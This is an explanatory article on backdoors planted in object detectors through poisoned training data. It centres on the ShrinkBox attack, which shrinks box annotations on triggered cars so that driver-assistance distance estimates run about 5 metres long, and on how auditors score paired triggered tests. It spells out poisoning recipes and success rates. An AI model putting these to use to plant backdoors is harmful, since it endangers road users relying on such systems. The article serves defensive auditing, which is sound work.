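# Detecting poisoned training data from the behaviour of a trained object detector

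## Object detectors, backdoors and what an auditor can test

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. For each object, it gives a class (such as "car" or "person"), a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a bounding box, which is a rectangle around the object described by its position, width and height. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians and other cars, and security scanners use them to find prohibited items. Detectors learn from images that people have labelled with boxes and classes. Anyone who can alter part of this training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns in training but shows only when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, is in view. On images without the trigger, a backdoored detector performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary accuracy tests do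 not expose the backdoor. An auditor needs other tests, and the options depend on how the detector produces its list of boxes from an image.

### From image to boxes

A detector produces far more boxes than it reports. *ODSCAN*, by Cheng, Shen and colleagues, gives the example of SSD, which outputs 8,732 candidate boxes for every image of 300 by 300 pixels, whatever the image contains. Two filters reduce this number. The confidence filter drops every candidate that scores below a threshold, usually 0.05. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates by keeping only the more confident box when two of the same class overlap heavily. On COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs, about 8 of SSD's 8,732 boxes remain.

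Intersection over union (IoU) measures how much two boxes overlap. It is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, and it runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a picture of a bear with four candidate boxes. The confidence filter removes two of them, a "kite" with confidence 0.01 and a stray "bear" with confidence 0.02. The other two are good "bear" boxes, each half as wide as the image and four fifths as high, slightly offset from one another. They share about 34% of the image and together cover about 46%, so their IoU is roughly 0.73. This is above the example's NMS threshold of 0.5, so NMS removes the less confident box and keeps the other.

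In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the candidates that exist before this last step "pre-NMS predictions". The form of these candidates depends on the detector's design.

One-stage detectors such as SSD and YOLO predict boxes and classes in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original YOLO, which lays a 7-by-7 grid over the image. Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, for 98 boxes in all. Each box's confidence score also reflects how well the box fits, because the score is trained to match the IoU between the predicted box and the annotated one.

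Two-stage detectors first look for regions that might contain an object of any kind, then decide what the object is. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), a proposal network scores about 20,000 reference boxes on a typical image. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) reduces these to about 2,000, and at test time a second network classifies and adjusts the 300 or fewer with the highest scores. A further round of NMS removes duplicate detections.

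DETR does not use NMS. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) gave the model 100 prediction slots. They matched each annotated object to exactly one slot during training and trained the remaining slots to output "no object", so the model rarely produces duplicates. Running NMS on the final output lowered accuracy slightly because it removed some correct boxes.

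The YOLO family has since moved the same way. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that by default outputs at most 300 boxes without NMS. It also has an optional dense output of 8,400 candidates, which still requires NMS. The paper notes that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS. An auditor whose test counts raw candidates needs the dense output, but a supplier may provide only the default one.

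### How a detector gets its score

The standard accuracy score is mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with the annotated box passes a threshold. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision. The average precision for one class is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off varies, and mAP is the mean over all classes.

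A detector's mAP depends heavily on the IoU threshold. Some studies report mAP only at an IoU of 0.5, while the usual COCO score averages over ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For example, if a test set holds a single car, with an annotated box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector returns one "car" box of 80 by 80 pixels with the same centre, the boxes share 6,400 pixels and together cover 10,000, so the IoU is 0.64. The prediction counts as correct at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 but not at the other seven thresholds, so the detector's mAP is 1 at the 0.5 threshold and 0.3 when averaged over all ten.

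The same gap appears in real models, but it is smaller. The basic DETR model of Carion and colleagues scores 62.4 out of 100 at an overlap threshold of 0.50, 44.2 at 0.75, and 42.0 when averaged across thresholds. A box of the wrong size can therefore lower a detector's score a lot or not at all, depending on which figure someone publishes.

### How poisoned data makes a backdoor

Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. For a detector, as *DETOUR* (2026) sets out, the loss typically has one part for wrong classes and another for boxes in the wrong place or of the wrong size. The attacker does not need to touch any of this machinery. It is enough to do the following:

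1. Pick some of the training images. Their share is the poisoning ratio, though some studies count annotated objects instead of images.
2. Stamp the trigger on them. In *DETOUR*'s notation the new image is x′ = x·(1 − m) + t·m, where x is the original, t is the trigger and m marks the pixels it covers.
3. Rewrite the annotations on those images to show the output the attacker wants.

The victim then trains on the clean and poisoned images together as usual. Only the trigger reliably distinguishes the two, so the easiest way to reduce the loss on both is for the detector to learn to produce the altered output when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise.

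*BadDet+* (2026) traces backdoor attacks to work by Gu and colleagues in 2017 on image classifiers, where the attacker can corrupt only one label per image. An object detector's training images can each contain several labelled boxes, which gives the attacker more to change. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) defined four attack effects, each produced by a different change to the annotations. Below, the victim class is the class of the attacked object, and the target class is the one the attacker wants the detector to report instead.

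- **Regional misclassification:** a trigger on an object makes the detector report it as the target class, which the attacker teaches by changing the class name and leaving the box as it was.
- **Global misclassification:** one trigger in the corner of the image turns every object in it into the target class, after training on images where the attacker has relabelled everything.
- **Object generation:** the detector reports a target-class object at the trigger, where there is none, because the attacker has added a false box there.
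- **Object disappearance:** the detector misses a victim-class object that carries the trigger, because the attacker has deleted the boxes of such objects.

Chan and colleagues tested all four attacks on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 with 10% to 30% of the images poisoned. They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. Object generation had the highest ASR, with a trigger of 9 by 9 pixels succeeding more than 95% of the time on both models and both datasets. Disappearance succeeded in 55% to 80% of cases, regional misclassification in 59% to 88% and global misclassification in 47% to 76%. Global misclassification is harder because the trigger may be far from the objects it has to affect. *BadDet+*, however, judges that earlier misclassification and disappearance attacks have had limited practical effect.

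The list of four is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues study attacks in which one trigger disrupts detection across the whole scene. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) introduced a size-only attack, which changes a box's width and height but not the object's class or whether the detector finds it.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Backdoor detection" can refer to three jobs. Model scanning means deciding before deployment whether a model has a backdoor, without knowing the trigger, and it gives one verdict per model. Input checking means deciding whether a particular image carries a trigger, usually while the detector is in use. Detector Cleanse, the defence that Chan and colleagues proposed alongside their attacks, is an input checker. The third job is deciding whether someone poisoned the training set, which the auditor may never have seen.

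The answers can differ in practice. Triggered images have little effect on a clean model. When Chan and colleagues ran their disappearance test on clean detectors, the measured success rate stayed below 5%. A poisoned training set also doesn't guarantee a working backdoor. Wang and colleagues trained a collection of backdoored detectors and had to filter out those in which the attack had failed. Other backdoors work only some of the time. When Chan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the images to make sheep disappear instead of people, the attack worked 37% of the time.

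A model can also be backdoored even if the dataset that comes with it is clean. Chan and colleagues took detectors trained on poisoned COCO images and trained them further on clean images from PASCAL VOC, a smaller benchmark. The object generation attack still worked more than 92% of the time, although the success rate of the regional misclassification attack dropped to about 18%. Someone who inspected only the VOC images would have found no sign of the remaining backdoors.

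Some backdoors may involve no poisoned data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes "natural" Trojans, which are vulnerabilities that come from shortcuts a model learns from unpoisoned data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can potentially exploit them like a planted trigger. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often get their models from third parties and can see little or none of the training data. Searching a dataset for poisoned examples was outside its scope.

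### What the auditor holds

Which of these questions an auditor can take on depends mostly on access.

| The auditor holds | Test this makes possible | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger and some held-out images | Compare the output with and without the trigger | Does the model have this backdoor? |
| Clean images and the final boxes | Measure ordinary accuracy | None of the three, on its own |
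| Weights and a library of known clean and backdoored models | Look for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights | Does the model have a backdoor? |
| Weights and a few clean images | Reconstruct a trigger | Does the model have a backdoor? |
| Raw candidate boxes, clean images and the class frequencies of the training data | Compare the mix of predicted classes with the mix in the training data | Does the model have a backdoor? |
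| The training set | Inspect images and annotations | Did someone poison the data? |

A backdoor is much easier to detect when the auditor knows the trigger. The auditor stamps the trigger on a copy of the held-out images to make a triggered validation set, then runs the model on it. This requires no access beyond the ability to run the model. If the boxes change as the attacker intended, and a clean detector's boxes do not change in the same way, the model has a backdoor. A negative result applies only to the pattern, size and placement that the auditor tried. An auditor who receives a model from a stranger will seldom know the trigger.

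An auditor who has the model's weights can use two methods. One is weight analysis, which needs no images and runs quickly, but Reese and colleagues found that it works best on small models with a reference set to compare against, and gets much worse on large ones. In one TrojAI round on object detection, teams had 185 example models to learn from, 96 clean and 89 backdoored. Cheng and colleagues report that the best weight analysis reached a ROC-AUC of 0.694. ROC-AUC is the probability that the test scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

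The alternative is trigger inversion, which uses optimisation to search for a pattern that makes the model misbehave consistently. Cheng and colleagues assume an auditor with full access to the weights and about 20 clean images per class. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, though it requires much more computation.

DistScan, a test by Wang and colleagues, doesn't need the model's weights. It relies on the observation that a clean detector's raw candidate detections fall into classes in roughly the same proportions as its training data, and that a backdoor disturbs those proportions even on clean images. The auditor therefore needs to know the class proportions of the training data, which Wang and colleagues consider realistic because many public models come with such statistics. But these statistics normally come from whoever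 supplied the model, and if the supplier is the attacker, they are no more trustworthy than the model.

An auditor who has the training set can look for the poison directly. Shahzad and colleagues argue that a quick scan would expose all four BadDet attacks, since the annotations contain boxes that are missing, out of place or plainly mislabelled. "Quick" seems optimistic for a large dataset. COCO has 118,000 training images with about seven annotated objects each, so software would have to do most of the checking of more than 800,000 boxes. If the scan finds a suspicious pattern, the auditor can treat it as a candidate trigger and stamp it on clean images to test whether the model learned it.

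## Training data poisoned only in the size of the boxes

ShrinkBox, the size-only attack that Shahzad and colleagues presented in July 2025, makes a detector draw too small a box around a car that carries the trigger. As far as they know, it is the first backdoor aimed specifically at a box's dimensions.

A slightly small box can matter a great deal when another program uses it in a calculation, though it would hardly matter to a person looking at it. ShrinkBox attacks cheap driver-assistance systems that rely on an ordinary camera, without radar or lidar (a laser sensor that measures range). These systems have to estimate each car's distance from the image, and they do so mainly from the size of its box.

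### Distance from the height of a box

*DECADE* (Shahzad, Hanif and Shafique, 2024) describes a way to estimate the distance to each object in a camera image. The method attaches to any detector and needs less computation than estimating the depth of every pixel, which is slow on a phone. For each detected object, a small network takes the class, the position, width, height and diagonal of the box, and an estimate of which way the object is facing, and returns a distance in metres.

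Height is the most reliable of the size measurements. A car seen from the side has a much wider box than the same car seen from behind at the same distance, but the two boxes are almost equally high. ShrinkBox therefore relates distance to height alone:

d = k/h + c

Here d is the distance in metres, h is the height of the box in pixels, and k and c are constants fitted to annotated images. For an ideal pinhole camera, c is 0 and k is the car's real height multiplied by the camera's focal length in pixels, so a car twice as far away has a box half as high.

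Shahzad and colleagues fitted this curve on KITTI, a driving dataset that includes measured distances. They used only cars that were 10 to 60 metres away and not cut off by the edge of the image. The curve's average error on held-out cars was 1.69 metres, about the same as DECADE's error with boxes from a clean detector. An attacker who controls the height of the box therefore controls most of the system's information about distance.

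### Shrinking the annotation

To poison an annotated car, the attacker uses the curve to estimate the car's distance from the height of its box, adds 5 metres, and shrinks the box to the height that the curve gives for the new distance. The width shrinks by the same percentage, so the box keeps its proportions. The attacker also pastes the trigger, a conspicuous patch, onto the car in the image.

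If c = 0 and a car 20 metres away has a box 100 pixels high, then k is 2,000. At 25 metres, the height would be 2,000/25 = 80 pixels. If the original box was 150 pixels wide, the new one is 120 pixels wide.

As one formula, the new height is kh/(k + 5h). The constant c cancels out, and the formula doesn't use the car's true distance, although KITTI provides it. Shahzad and colleagues avoided the true distance because the curve is imperfect. Suppose an unusually low car at 20 metres has a box only 78 pixels high. Setting its box to the curve's height for 25 metres would enlarge it to 80 pixels. The curve's estimated distance for a 78-pixel box is 25.6 metres, and adding 5 metres to that gives a height of about 65 pixels, so the box shrinks as intended.

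When either the old or the new box lies entirely inside the other, their intersection is the smaller box and their union is the larger one, so their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger. In the 20-metre example both sides shrink to 0.8 of their length, so the IoU is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The position of the small box within the large one doesn't affect the result.

With c = 0, the IoU for a car at distance d is (d/(d + 5))². It varies a lot with distance, because an extra 5 metres increases the distance by half for a car at 10 metres but by only a tenth for a car at 50 metres.

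| True distance | Original height | Shrunk height | Height ratio | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 200 px | 133 px | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 20 m | 100 px | 80 px | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 50 m | 40 px | 36 px | 0.91 | 0.83 |

The box loses less than 4 pixels of height at 50 metres, but a third of its height and more than half of its area at 10 metres. The IoU is above 0.5 for every car beyond about 12 metres, and above 0.75 for every car beyond about 32 metres. So the attack changes the box most for nearby cars, where an error of 5 metres is also most dangerous. Shahzad and colleagues illustrate how inconspicuous the change is with a box that has lost 34% of its area, which gives an IoU of 0.66 and corresponds to a car about 22 metres away in this simplified example.

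Because the class label is still right, only the part of the loss that measures box errors teaches the detector to shrink its boxes. In *DETOUR*, this part includes a term proportional to 1 − IoU, and many other detectors use something similar. For the car at 20 metres, a detector that ignores the trigger and draws the correct box gets a penalty of 0.36 on that term, before weighting. It can reduce the penalty to 0 by learning to draw the smaller box when the trigger is present. For the car at 50 metres, the penalty for ignoring the trigger is only 0.17. The detectors that Shahzad and colleagues trained learned to shrink the box in response to the trigger, in the best cases for more than 95% of triggered cars.

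### What happens to the distance estimates

Shahzad and colleagues trained 54 poisoned detectors, using six YOLO models and nine levels of poisoning, plus a clean version of each model. They passed the detectors' boxes to DECADE and compared its distance estimates with the measured distances for 1,701 held-out cars. The mean absolute error was between 1.62 and 1.71 metres with clean detectors. With poisoned detectors, the error was similar on cars without the trigger but reached about 5.5 metres on triggered cars in the worst case.

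The paper reports this increase as 3.3 times in one place, from 1.67 to 5.51 metres, and as 3.1 times in two others. It shows no calculation for the second figure, though 5 metres divided by 1.62 would give it. The 5.51-metre error was the worst result and came from a YOLOv9m detector trained with half of the eligible cars poisoned. The clean version of that model had an error of 1.62 metres, so the like-for-like increase is closer to 3.4 times. These discrepancies matter less than the variation between detectors. One small model, which had learned to shrink the box in just under a third of cases, had an error of only 2.56 metres.

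Adding 5 metres to a system that is already wrong by 1.6 metres gives an error of about 5 metres, not 6.6, because the ordinary errors go in both directions. If DECADE would normally place one car 2 metres too near and another 2 metres too far, adding 5 metres makes the errors 3 and 7 metres, which average 5.

DECADE's design offers little protection against ShrinkBox. Shahzad and colleagues gave it several measurements of each object, partly so that a detector's mistake in one would do less damage. But ShrinkBox reduces the height, width and diagonal by the same factor, so all three imply the same wrong distance. Fine-tuning DECADE on a particular detector's boxes lowered its mean error from 1.62 to 1.38 metres with a clean YOLOv8 model. This shouldn't help against a backdoor if the fine-tuning images don't contain the trigger, because the detector's boxes on those images are normal.

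A 5-metre error is slightly more than the length of an average car, about 4.5 metres. If a driver is closing on another car at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), a system that reads every distance 5 metres too long will issue its warning half a second late. Shahzad and colleagues argue that warnings could come late or not at all, but they measured only the distance errors, not their effect on a warning system. A vehicle with radar would have a second measurement of distance that the attack doesn't affect.

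### Shrinking a box to nothing

In an earlier attack, Luo, Li and colleagues (2022, *Untargeted Backdoor Attack Against Object Detection*) also edited only the width and height of triggered objects' boxes, but set both to zero. They left the centre and the class unchanged. By the nested-box rule, the IoU with the original box is then 0. The aim was to remove the box, so that the trained detector would overlook any object with the trigger, whatever its class.

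Luo and colleagues measured the attack by its effect on mAP. On COCO images with a trigger on every object, a clean Faster R-CNN scored 35.2 and the backdoored one scored 10.6. On ordinary images, the clean model scored 37.4 and the backdoored one 36.9. The patch covered 1% of each box and did little harm by itself, since the clean model lost only 2.2 points on triggered images. Two other detectors gave similar results.

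*BadDet+* repeated the attack and checked whether each triggered object had really disappeared. In many cases it hadn't:

| Detector | mAP on triggered images | Triggered objects that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS (one-stage) | 4.9 | 29% |
| Faster R-CNN (two-stage) | 3.8 | 44% |
| DINO (related to DETR) | 0.2 | 98% |

The mAP of 4.9 for FCOS is misleading on its own, because the model still detected about 71% of triggered objects. The backdoored models often produced duplicate boxes and "phantom" boxes near the object, which lower mAP even when a good box is also there. *BadDet+* suggests that training on boxes of zero size probably causes these extra boxes.

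Deleting the boxes outright did not make the attack much more reliable. The share of objects that disappeared rose to 35% on FCOS, fell to 40% on Faster R-CNN and hardly changed on DINO. But Faster R-CNN was much more accurate on clean images with deleted boxes (36.6) than with zero-size boxes (20.4). The 20.4 is hard to reconcile with the 36.9 that Luo and colleagues reported for zero-size boxes on the same type of detector. The two groups' training code may treat zero-size boxes differently.

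There is no sharp line between a shrunken box and a missing one. *BadDet+* counts an object as gone if the detector reports no box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5. In the ShrinkBox example, the box for the car at 10 metres has an IoU of 0.44, so the car counts as gone, even though the driver-assistance system would still receive the box and would place the car at 15 metres.

### Moving a box, and other errors of position

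A backdoor can also move a box without changing its size. The height doesn't change, so the formula d = k/h + c gives the same distance, but the direction is wrong, and a car may seem to be in the next lane.

In *object-detection-feb2023* (2023), a collection of clean and backdoored models that NIST, the US standards institute, built for TrojAI, some triggers shift a box by its own full size. *Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) shifts the box by a fixed offset and keeps its class. Its trigger is an overlap between two ordinary objects, such as a person standing in front of a sheep. The poisoned annotations include a second "sheep" box, shifted to the right, and an additional loss term adjusts the confidence scores so that non-maximum suppression removes the correct box. Across four versions of YOLO, the attack worked in 78% to 83% of cases on COCO and in 93% to 95% on PASCAL VOC.

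The attack in *Phantom* requires the attacker to change the loss as well as the training data, and it fails on detectors such as DETR that don't use NMS. ShrinkBox has neither limitation. Shahzad and colleagues changed only the images and annotations, and half of the models they tested were versions of YOLOv10, which does not need NMS.

Researchers have planted similar backdoors in other models that output positions or distances. In *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) attacked a face detector that also marks the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. They rotated these points in the poisoned annotations. A face-recognition system uses the points to straighten each face before identifying it, so it would straighten a face with the trigger incorrectly. As in ShrinkBox, the detector still finds the object, but the program that uses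 its output goes wrong.

*BadDepth* (2025) attacks models that estimate the depth of every pixel, which are the main alternative to DECADE's approach. It uses a segmentation model to outline the object carrying the trigger, then alters the depth values in the training data only within that outline. Replacing a box-based distance estimator with a pixel-based one would therefore stop ShrinkBox but would not rule out a backdoor that makes a car seem farther away. *IAG* (2025) targets models that locate an object from a description in words. In one example, a user asks where a man is and the model returns the box of a group of animals elsewhere in the picture.

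None of these attacks on position and depth changes only the size of a detector's boxes, and recent work on detector backdoors still tends to leave out attacks on size. In April 2026, *DETOUR* collected six attack goals from earlier studies, all of them forms of misclassification, generation or disappearance. *ODPure*, a defence published that September, describes the same three types. For detectors that work on camera images, the evidence on size-only attacks still seems to come only from ShrinkBox, which tested one class of object, one dataset and one family of detectors, with a trigger pasted into the images digitally.

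## Testing a detector on triggered copies of a validation set

To show that ShrinkBox works, Shahzad and colleagues ran their detectors on the same images with and without the trigger. An auditor who has the trigger can do the same. The test is easy to run, but the wrong scoring method can easily hide or exaggerate the backdoor, especially when the trigger changes only the size of a box.

### The paired test

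The test goes as follows:

1. Take held-out images with annotated boxes, and pick out the objects that the attack targets, such as cars large enough to carry the patch.
2. Copy the images and paste the trigger onto those objects, with the size and position that the attacker used in training.
3. Keep two sets of annotations for the copies: the true boxes, and the altered boxes that the attacker wants the detector to draw.
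4. Run the detector on the originals and on the copies, with the same settings.
5. Find the predicted box for each object in both runs. Compare the two boxes with each other and with both sets of annotations.
6. Do the same with a clean detector of the same design, to see what the trigger does to a model without a backdoor.

The two images in a pair differ only in the trigger, so a difference in the output can't come from the lighting, the background or an unusual car. *AnywhereDoor* (2025), which presents a backdoor with several possible goals, uses the detector's output on the untriggered image as the reference. When the goal is to remove objects, it counts how many boxes in that output are missing from the output on the triggered image.

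For a size-only attack, the natural equivalent is the height of the box with the trigger divided by its height without it. If the attacker shrinks a 100-pixel box to 80 pixels, as in the earlier example of a car 20 metres away, the ratio is 0.8. For an unaffected detector, it is close to 1. This comparison needs no annotations, and it cancels out systematic errors, since a detector that draws every box 3% too tall does so with and without the trigger.

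Many images contain several eligible objects. *BadDet+* makes a separate copy of the image for each of these objects, so only one carries the trigger at a time. This takes more runs, but it prevents a patch on one car from covering part of the next car or affecting its box.

### The ShrinkBox experiment

Shahzad and colleagues started with 6,699 training images and 782 validation images from KITTI. They narrowed down the annotated objects in three steps:

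| Objects | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated objects | 35,450 | 4,140 |
| Cars 10 to 60 metres away, not cut off by the edge of the image | 20,164 | 2,351 |
| Of these, cars that other objects hide only partly or not at all | 14,800 | 1,701 |

They made the last cut because patches on overlapping cars might also overlap and disrupt training. Their poisoning ratios are shares of the 14,800 eligible cars, so a ratio of 4% means 592 cars, or about 1.7% of all the annotated objects in the training set. The trigger was an opaque picture of a Poké Ball in the centre of the car's box, 40% as high as the box.

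The 6 clean and 54 poisoned detectors were tiny, small and medium versions of YOLOv9 (t, s and m) and nano, small and medium versions of YOLOv10 (n, s and m). The nine poisoning ratios applied only to the training set. Shahzad and colleagues tested every poisoned detector with the trigger on all 1,701 eligible validation cars. Because there was only one detector for each combination of model and ratio, a difference of a point or two could be due to chance.

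To measure success, they first matched each predicted box to an altered box, requiring an IoU of at least 0.6. They then compared heights. A match counts as a success if

h_pred < h_alt + (h_true − h_alt) × (1 − X)

where h_pred is the height of the predicted box, h_alt that of the altered box and h_true that of the true box. X is a strictness setting: the higher it is, the closer the prediction has to be to the altered height. ASR@X is the number of successes divided by the number of matches.

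If the true height is 100 pixels and the altered height is 80, the limit is 80 + 20 × 0.5 = 90 pixels at X = 0.5 and 80 + 20 × 0.1 = 82 pixels at X = 0.9. The rule has no lower limit on height, so a 70-pixel box counts as a success at either setting.

The halfway rule is lenient. In the simplified example where distance is 2,000 divided by height, a box just under 90 pixels high gives a distance of a little over 22 metres. The attacker wanted 25 metres, but an error of only 2.2 metres can count as a success at X = 0.5. At X = 0.9, the car has to appear at least 24.4 metres away.

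Most of the success rates in the paper use X = 0.5. With 1% of the eligible cars (148 cars) poisoned, the attack worked on 87.3% of matched cars with YOLOv10m and 63.2% with YOLOv9t, but only about 31% with YOLOv10n (the paper gives both 31.3% and 31.8%). With 2% poisoned, the rates for YOLOv9 were 81.5% for the tiny model, 88.3% for the small one and 91.9% for the medium one. The rate for YOLOv9m reached 96% with 4% poisoned, but only 97.2% with half poisoned.

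The larger models learned the backdoor from fewer poisoned examples. Shahzad and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' greater capacity to pick up varied associations in the data. More poisoned data largely closed the gap, and at a poisoning ratio of 20% the three YOLOv9 models had almost identical success rates. Stricter values of X lowered the success rates.

### Two sets of boxes, two different scores

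Shahzad and colleagues argue that a detector with the ShrinkBox backdoor will score well on mAP even on triggered images. This is true if those images are scored against the altered annotations, as they were in the paper, because a detector that shrinks its boxes as the attacker intended will match those annotations.

At poisoning ratios of 10% and 20%, the average precision for cars differed by at most 1.5 points between clean and triggered images. At 1%, it was lower on triggered images by 15.3 points for YOLOv9t, 8.2 for YOLOv9s and 6.8 for YOLOv9m. These gaps arose mostly because the backdoor failed. When a detector draws a normal box around a triggered car, the box is larger than the altered annotation, which lowers the score. At the highest ratios, the detectors scored better on triggered cars than on clean ones, with the largest difference at 75%.

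An auditor who scored the detector only against the altered boxes could therefore suspect a model with a poorly learned backdoor and pass one with a well-learned backdoor, because only the poorly learned one would lower the score. This could happen if the supplier of the model also supplied the triggered validation set. An auditor who pastes the trigger onto independently annotated images has the true boxes and can score against those.

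Suppose a detector finds every car, raises no false alarms and draws exactly the altered box around each triggered car. The table shows its mAP against the true boxes if all the cars are at the same distance d. It uses the simplified formula from the previous section, in which the IoU of the altered and true boxes is (d/(d + 5))².

| Distance | IoU of altered and true box | mAP at 0.50 | mAP averaged from 0.50 to 0.95 |
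|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m | 0.64 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 30 m | 0.73 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50 m | 0.83 | 1 | 0.70 |

At 20 metres, the averaged score falls to 0.30, but the score at 0.50 stays the same. Both scores would be 1 at every distance if they were measured against the altered boxes. So mAP can reveal the attack only if it is measured against the true boxes. For cars more than about 12 metres away, it also needs a threshold above 0.50.

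A clean detector that ignores the patch would show the reverse pattern. At 20 metres its averaged score would be 1 against the true boxes and 0.30 against the altered ones. The two scores together are more informative than either one alone, because a low score against the true boxes might just mean that the detector is bad, but a bad detector would not be expected to score much higher against boxes shrunk in the way the attacker chose.

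In 2022, Chan and colleagues scored a detector's output on triggered images against both the true labels and the labels altered by the attack. Their regional misclassification attack on Faster R-CNN aimed to make the detector label every object in COCO images as a "person". The backdoored detector had an mAP of 56.7 against the altered labels and 5.3 against the true ones. *Object Detection Poisoning*, in the documentation for Armory, a toolkit for testing models against attacks, recommends the same two measurements, with the average precision on clean images as a baseline.

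Averaging over classes can hide an attack too. When Chan and colleagues used a trigger to make people disappear from COCO images, Faster R-CNN's average precision for "person" fell from 56.8 on clean images to 11.2 on triggered ones, both measured against the true labels. Its mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9 to 36.1. ShrinkBox also attacks a single class, so an auditor should look at the score for cars. Chan and colleagues used an IoU threshold of 0.5 throughout, which was fine for attacks that change the class or remove the box, but an auditor using it would miss most of the ShrinkBox attack.

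### Nearby cars and the success rate

ASR@X compares heights directly, so it avoids the problem with mAP, but its matching step creates another. A prediction is counted only if its IoU with the altered box is at least 0.6. If the backdoor fails and the detector draws a normal-sized box, the IoU in the simplified example is below 0.6 for any car nearer than about 17 metres. ASR@X then leaves out the failure, because it divides by the number of matches rather than the number of triggered cars.

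For example, suppose the detector is tested on 100 triggered cars at 12 metres, and it shrinks 60 boxes as intended and draws 40 normally. The normal boxes have an IoU of about 0.50 with the altered ones, so they don't match. The success rate is 60 out of 60, or 100%, although the backdoor worked on only 60% of the cars.

Partly shrunken boxes hardly help, because the success rate is almost uninformative for the closest cars. At 10 metres, the true height is 200 pixels and the altered height is 133. At X = 0.5, a prediction below 167 pixels is a success and one above about 172 pixels no longer matches, so only predictions between those heights can count as failures.

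A clean detector will sometimes draw a box around a distant car that is small enough to count as a successful attack. At 50 metres, the attacker shrinks the box height from 40 pixels to about 36, so the halfway limit (X = 0.5) is only 4.5% below the true height. If a clean detector's box heights were scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 5%, about 18% of cars at 50 metres would count as successful attacks, compared with about 2% at 20 metres. Some of the 31% for YOLOv10n may be noise of this kind.

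These two biases probably don't account for much of the highest success rates. The distance errors provide a partial check. Detectors with success rates of 95% or more led to an average error of at least 5 metres across the triggered cars. If a fifth of the cars had kept their normal boxes, with the usual error of about 1.6 metres, and the rest were 5 metres off, the average would have been only about 4.3 metres. This check assumes that the average includes the cars that ASR@X leaves out.

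A better success rate would keep every triggered car in the denominator. *BadDet+* does this for disappearance attacks, dividing the number of objects that vanish by the number that carry the trigger. For ShrinkBox, an auditor could match each prediction to the true box or the altered box, whichever it overlaps more, and report the shares of all triggered cars that had a shrunken box, a normal box or no box.

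Some cars might have two boxes, one shrunken and one normal. Misclassification attacks can produce similar duplicates. *BadDet+* repeated the original BadDet attack on FCOS and found that 99% of triggered objects appeared under the attacker's class, but 76% still appeared under their true class. The success rate alone made the attack look nearly perfect. ASR@X likewise doesn't show whether a normal box remains beside the shrunken one. If it does, the distance estimator would get two conflicting distances for the same car.

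### Telling the backdoor from the patch

A patch can change a detector's output even if the detector has no backdoor, because it hides part of the object and adds edges and colours that the detector may not have seen on a car. The ShrinkBox patch is fairly large. On a box 100 pixels high and 150 wide, it measures 40 by 40 pixels and covers about 11% of the box.

The obvious control is to run clean detectors on the triggered images. Shahzad and colleagues report accuracy and distance error for their six clean models only on clean images, so their comparison of poisoned detectors with and without the trigger combines the effect of the backdoor with any effect of the patch itself. Chan and colleagues ran this control for their disappearance attack.

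The ShrinkBox results are still good evidence that the backdoor causes most of the attack's success. The patches were the same for every detector, but the success rate ranged from about 31% to over 95% depending on the model and the amount of poisoned data. For YOLOv10n, the patch and ordinary errors together probably explain no more than the 31% seen at the lowest poisoning ratio. A clean model might still draw slightly smaller boxes around cars with a large picture in the middle, which would inflate all the results a little, but six more test runs would settle whether it does.

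Another control is to paste on something that resembles the trigger but should not activate the backdoor. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger is a particular spatial relation between two objects, such as a person and an umbrella. The paper measures a "false trigger rate", the share of video frames without the correct relation in which the attack still activates. For ShrinkBox, the equivalent would be to paste a different picture of the same size in the same place. If that also shrinks the boxes, either the detector is sensitive to patches in general or the attacker's trigger is less specific than it seems.

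TrojAI built such controls into its data. In the 2023 collection of object detectors, NIST included "spurious" triggers, which either have an invalid form or appear in the images of a clean model. They leave the annotations unchanged. Reese and colleagues explain that in earlier rounds on image classification, the programme put triggers on objects of other classes during training so that the model would learn the intended link between trigger and victim class. Otherwise it might learn only to recognise the patch. These images also make the models harder to scan, because a patch in the training data is no longer a sure sign of a backdoor.

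Each model in the 2023 collection comes with 20 clean example images. The poisoned models also have 20 examples with the trigger applied and a separate image file of the trigger. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2022) had earlier released 144 detectors trained on COCO, a known percentage of them poisoned with a known trigger. Anyone writing code for a paired test can try it first on models like these, where the right answer is public. NIST kept the competition's test models on its own server.

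The TrojAI collections don't include a trigger that changes only a box's size. Their closest equivalent moves a box by its own full size, so the new box has an IoU of 0 with the old one and fails at every threshold. Code that handles that shift correctly could still miss a box that has lost a fifth of its height.

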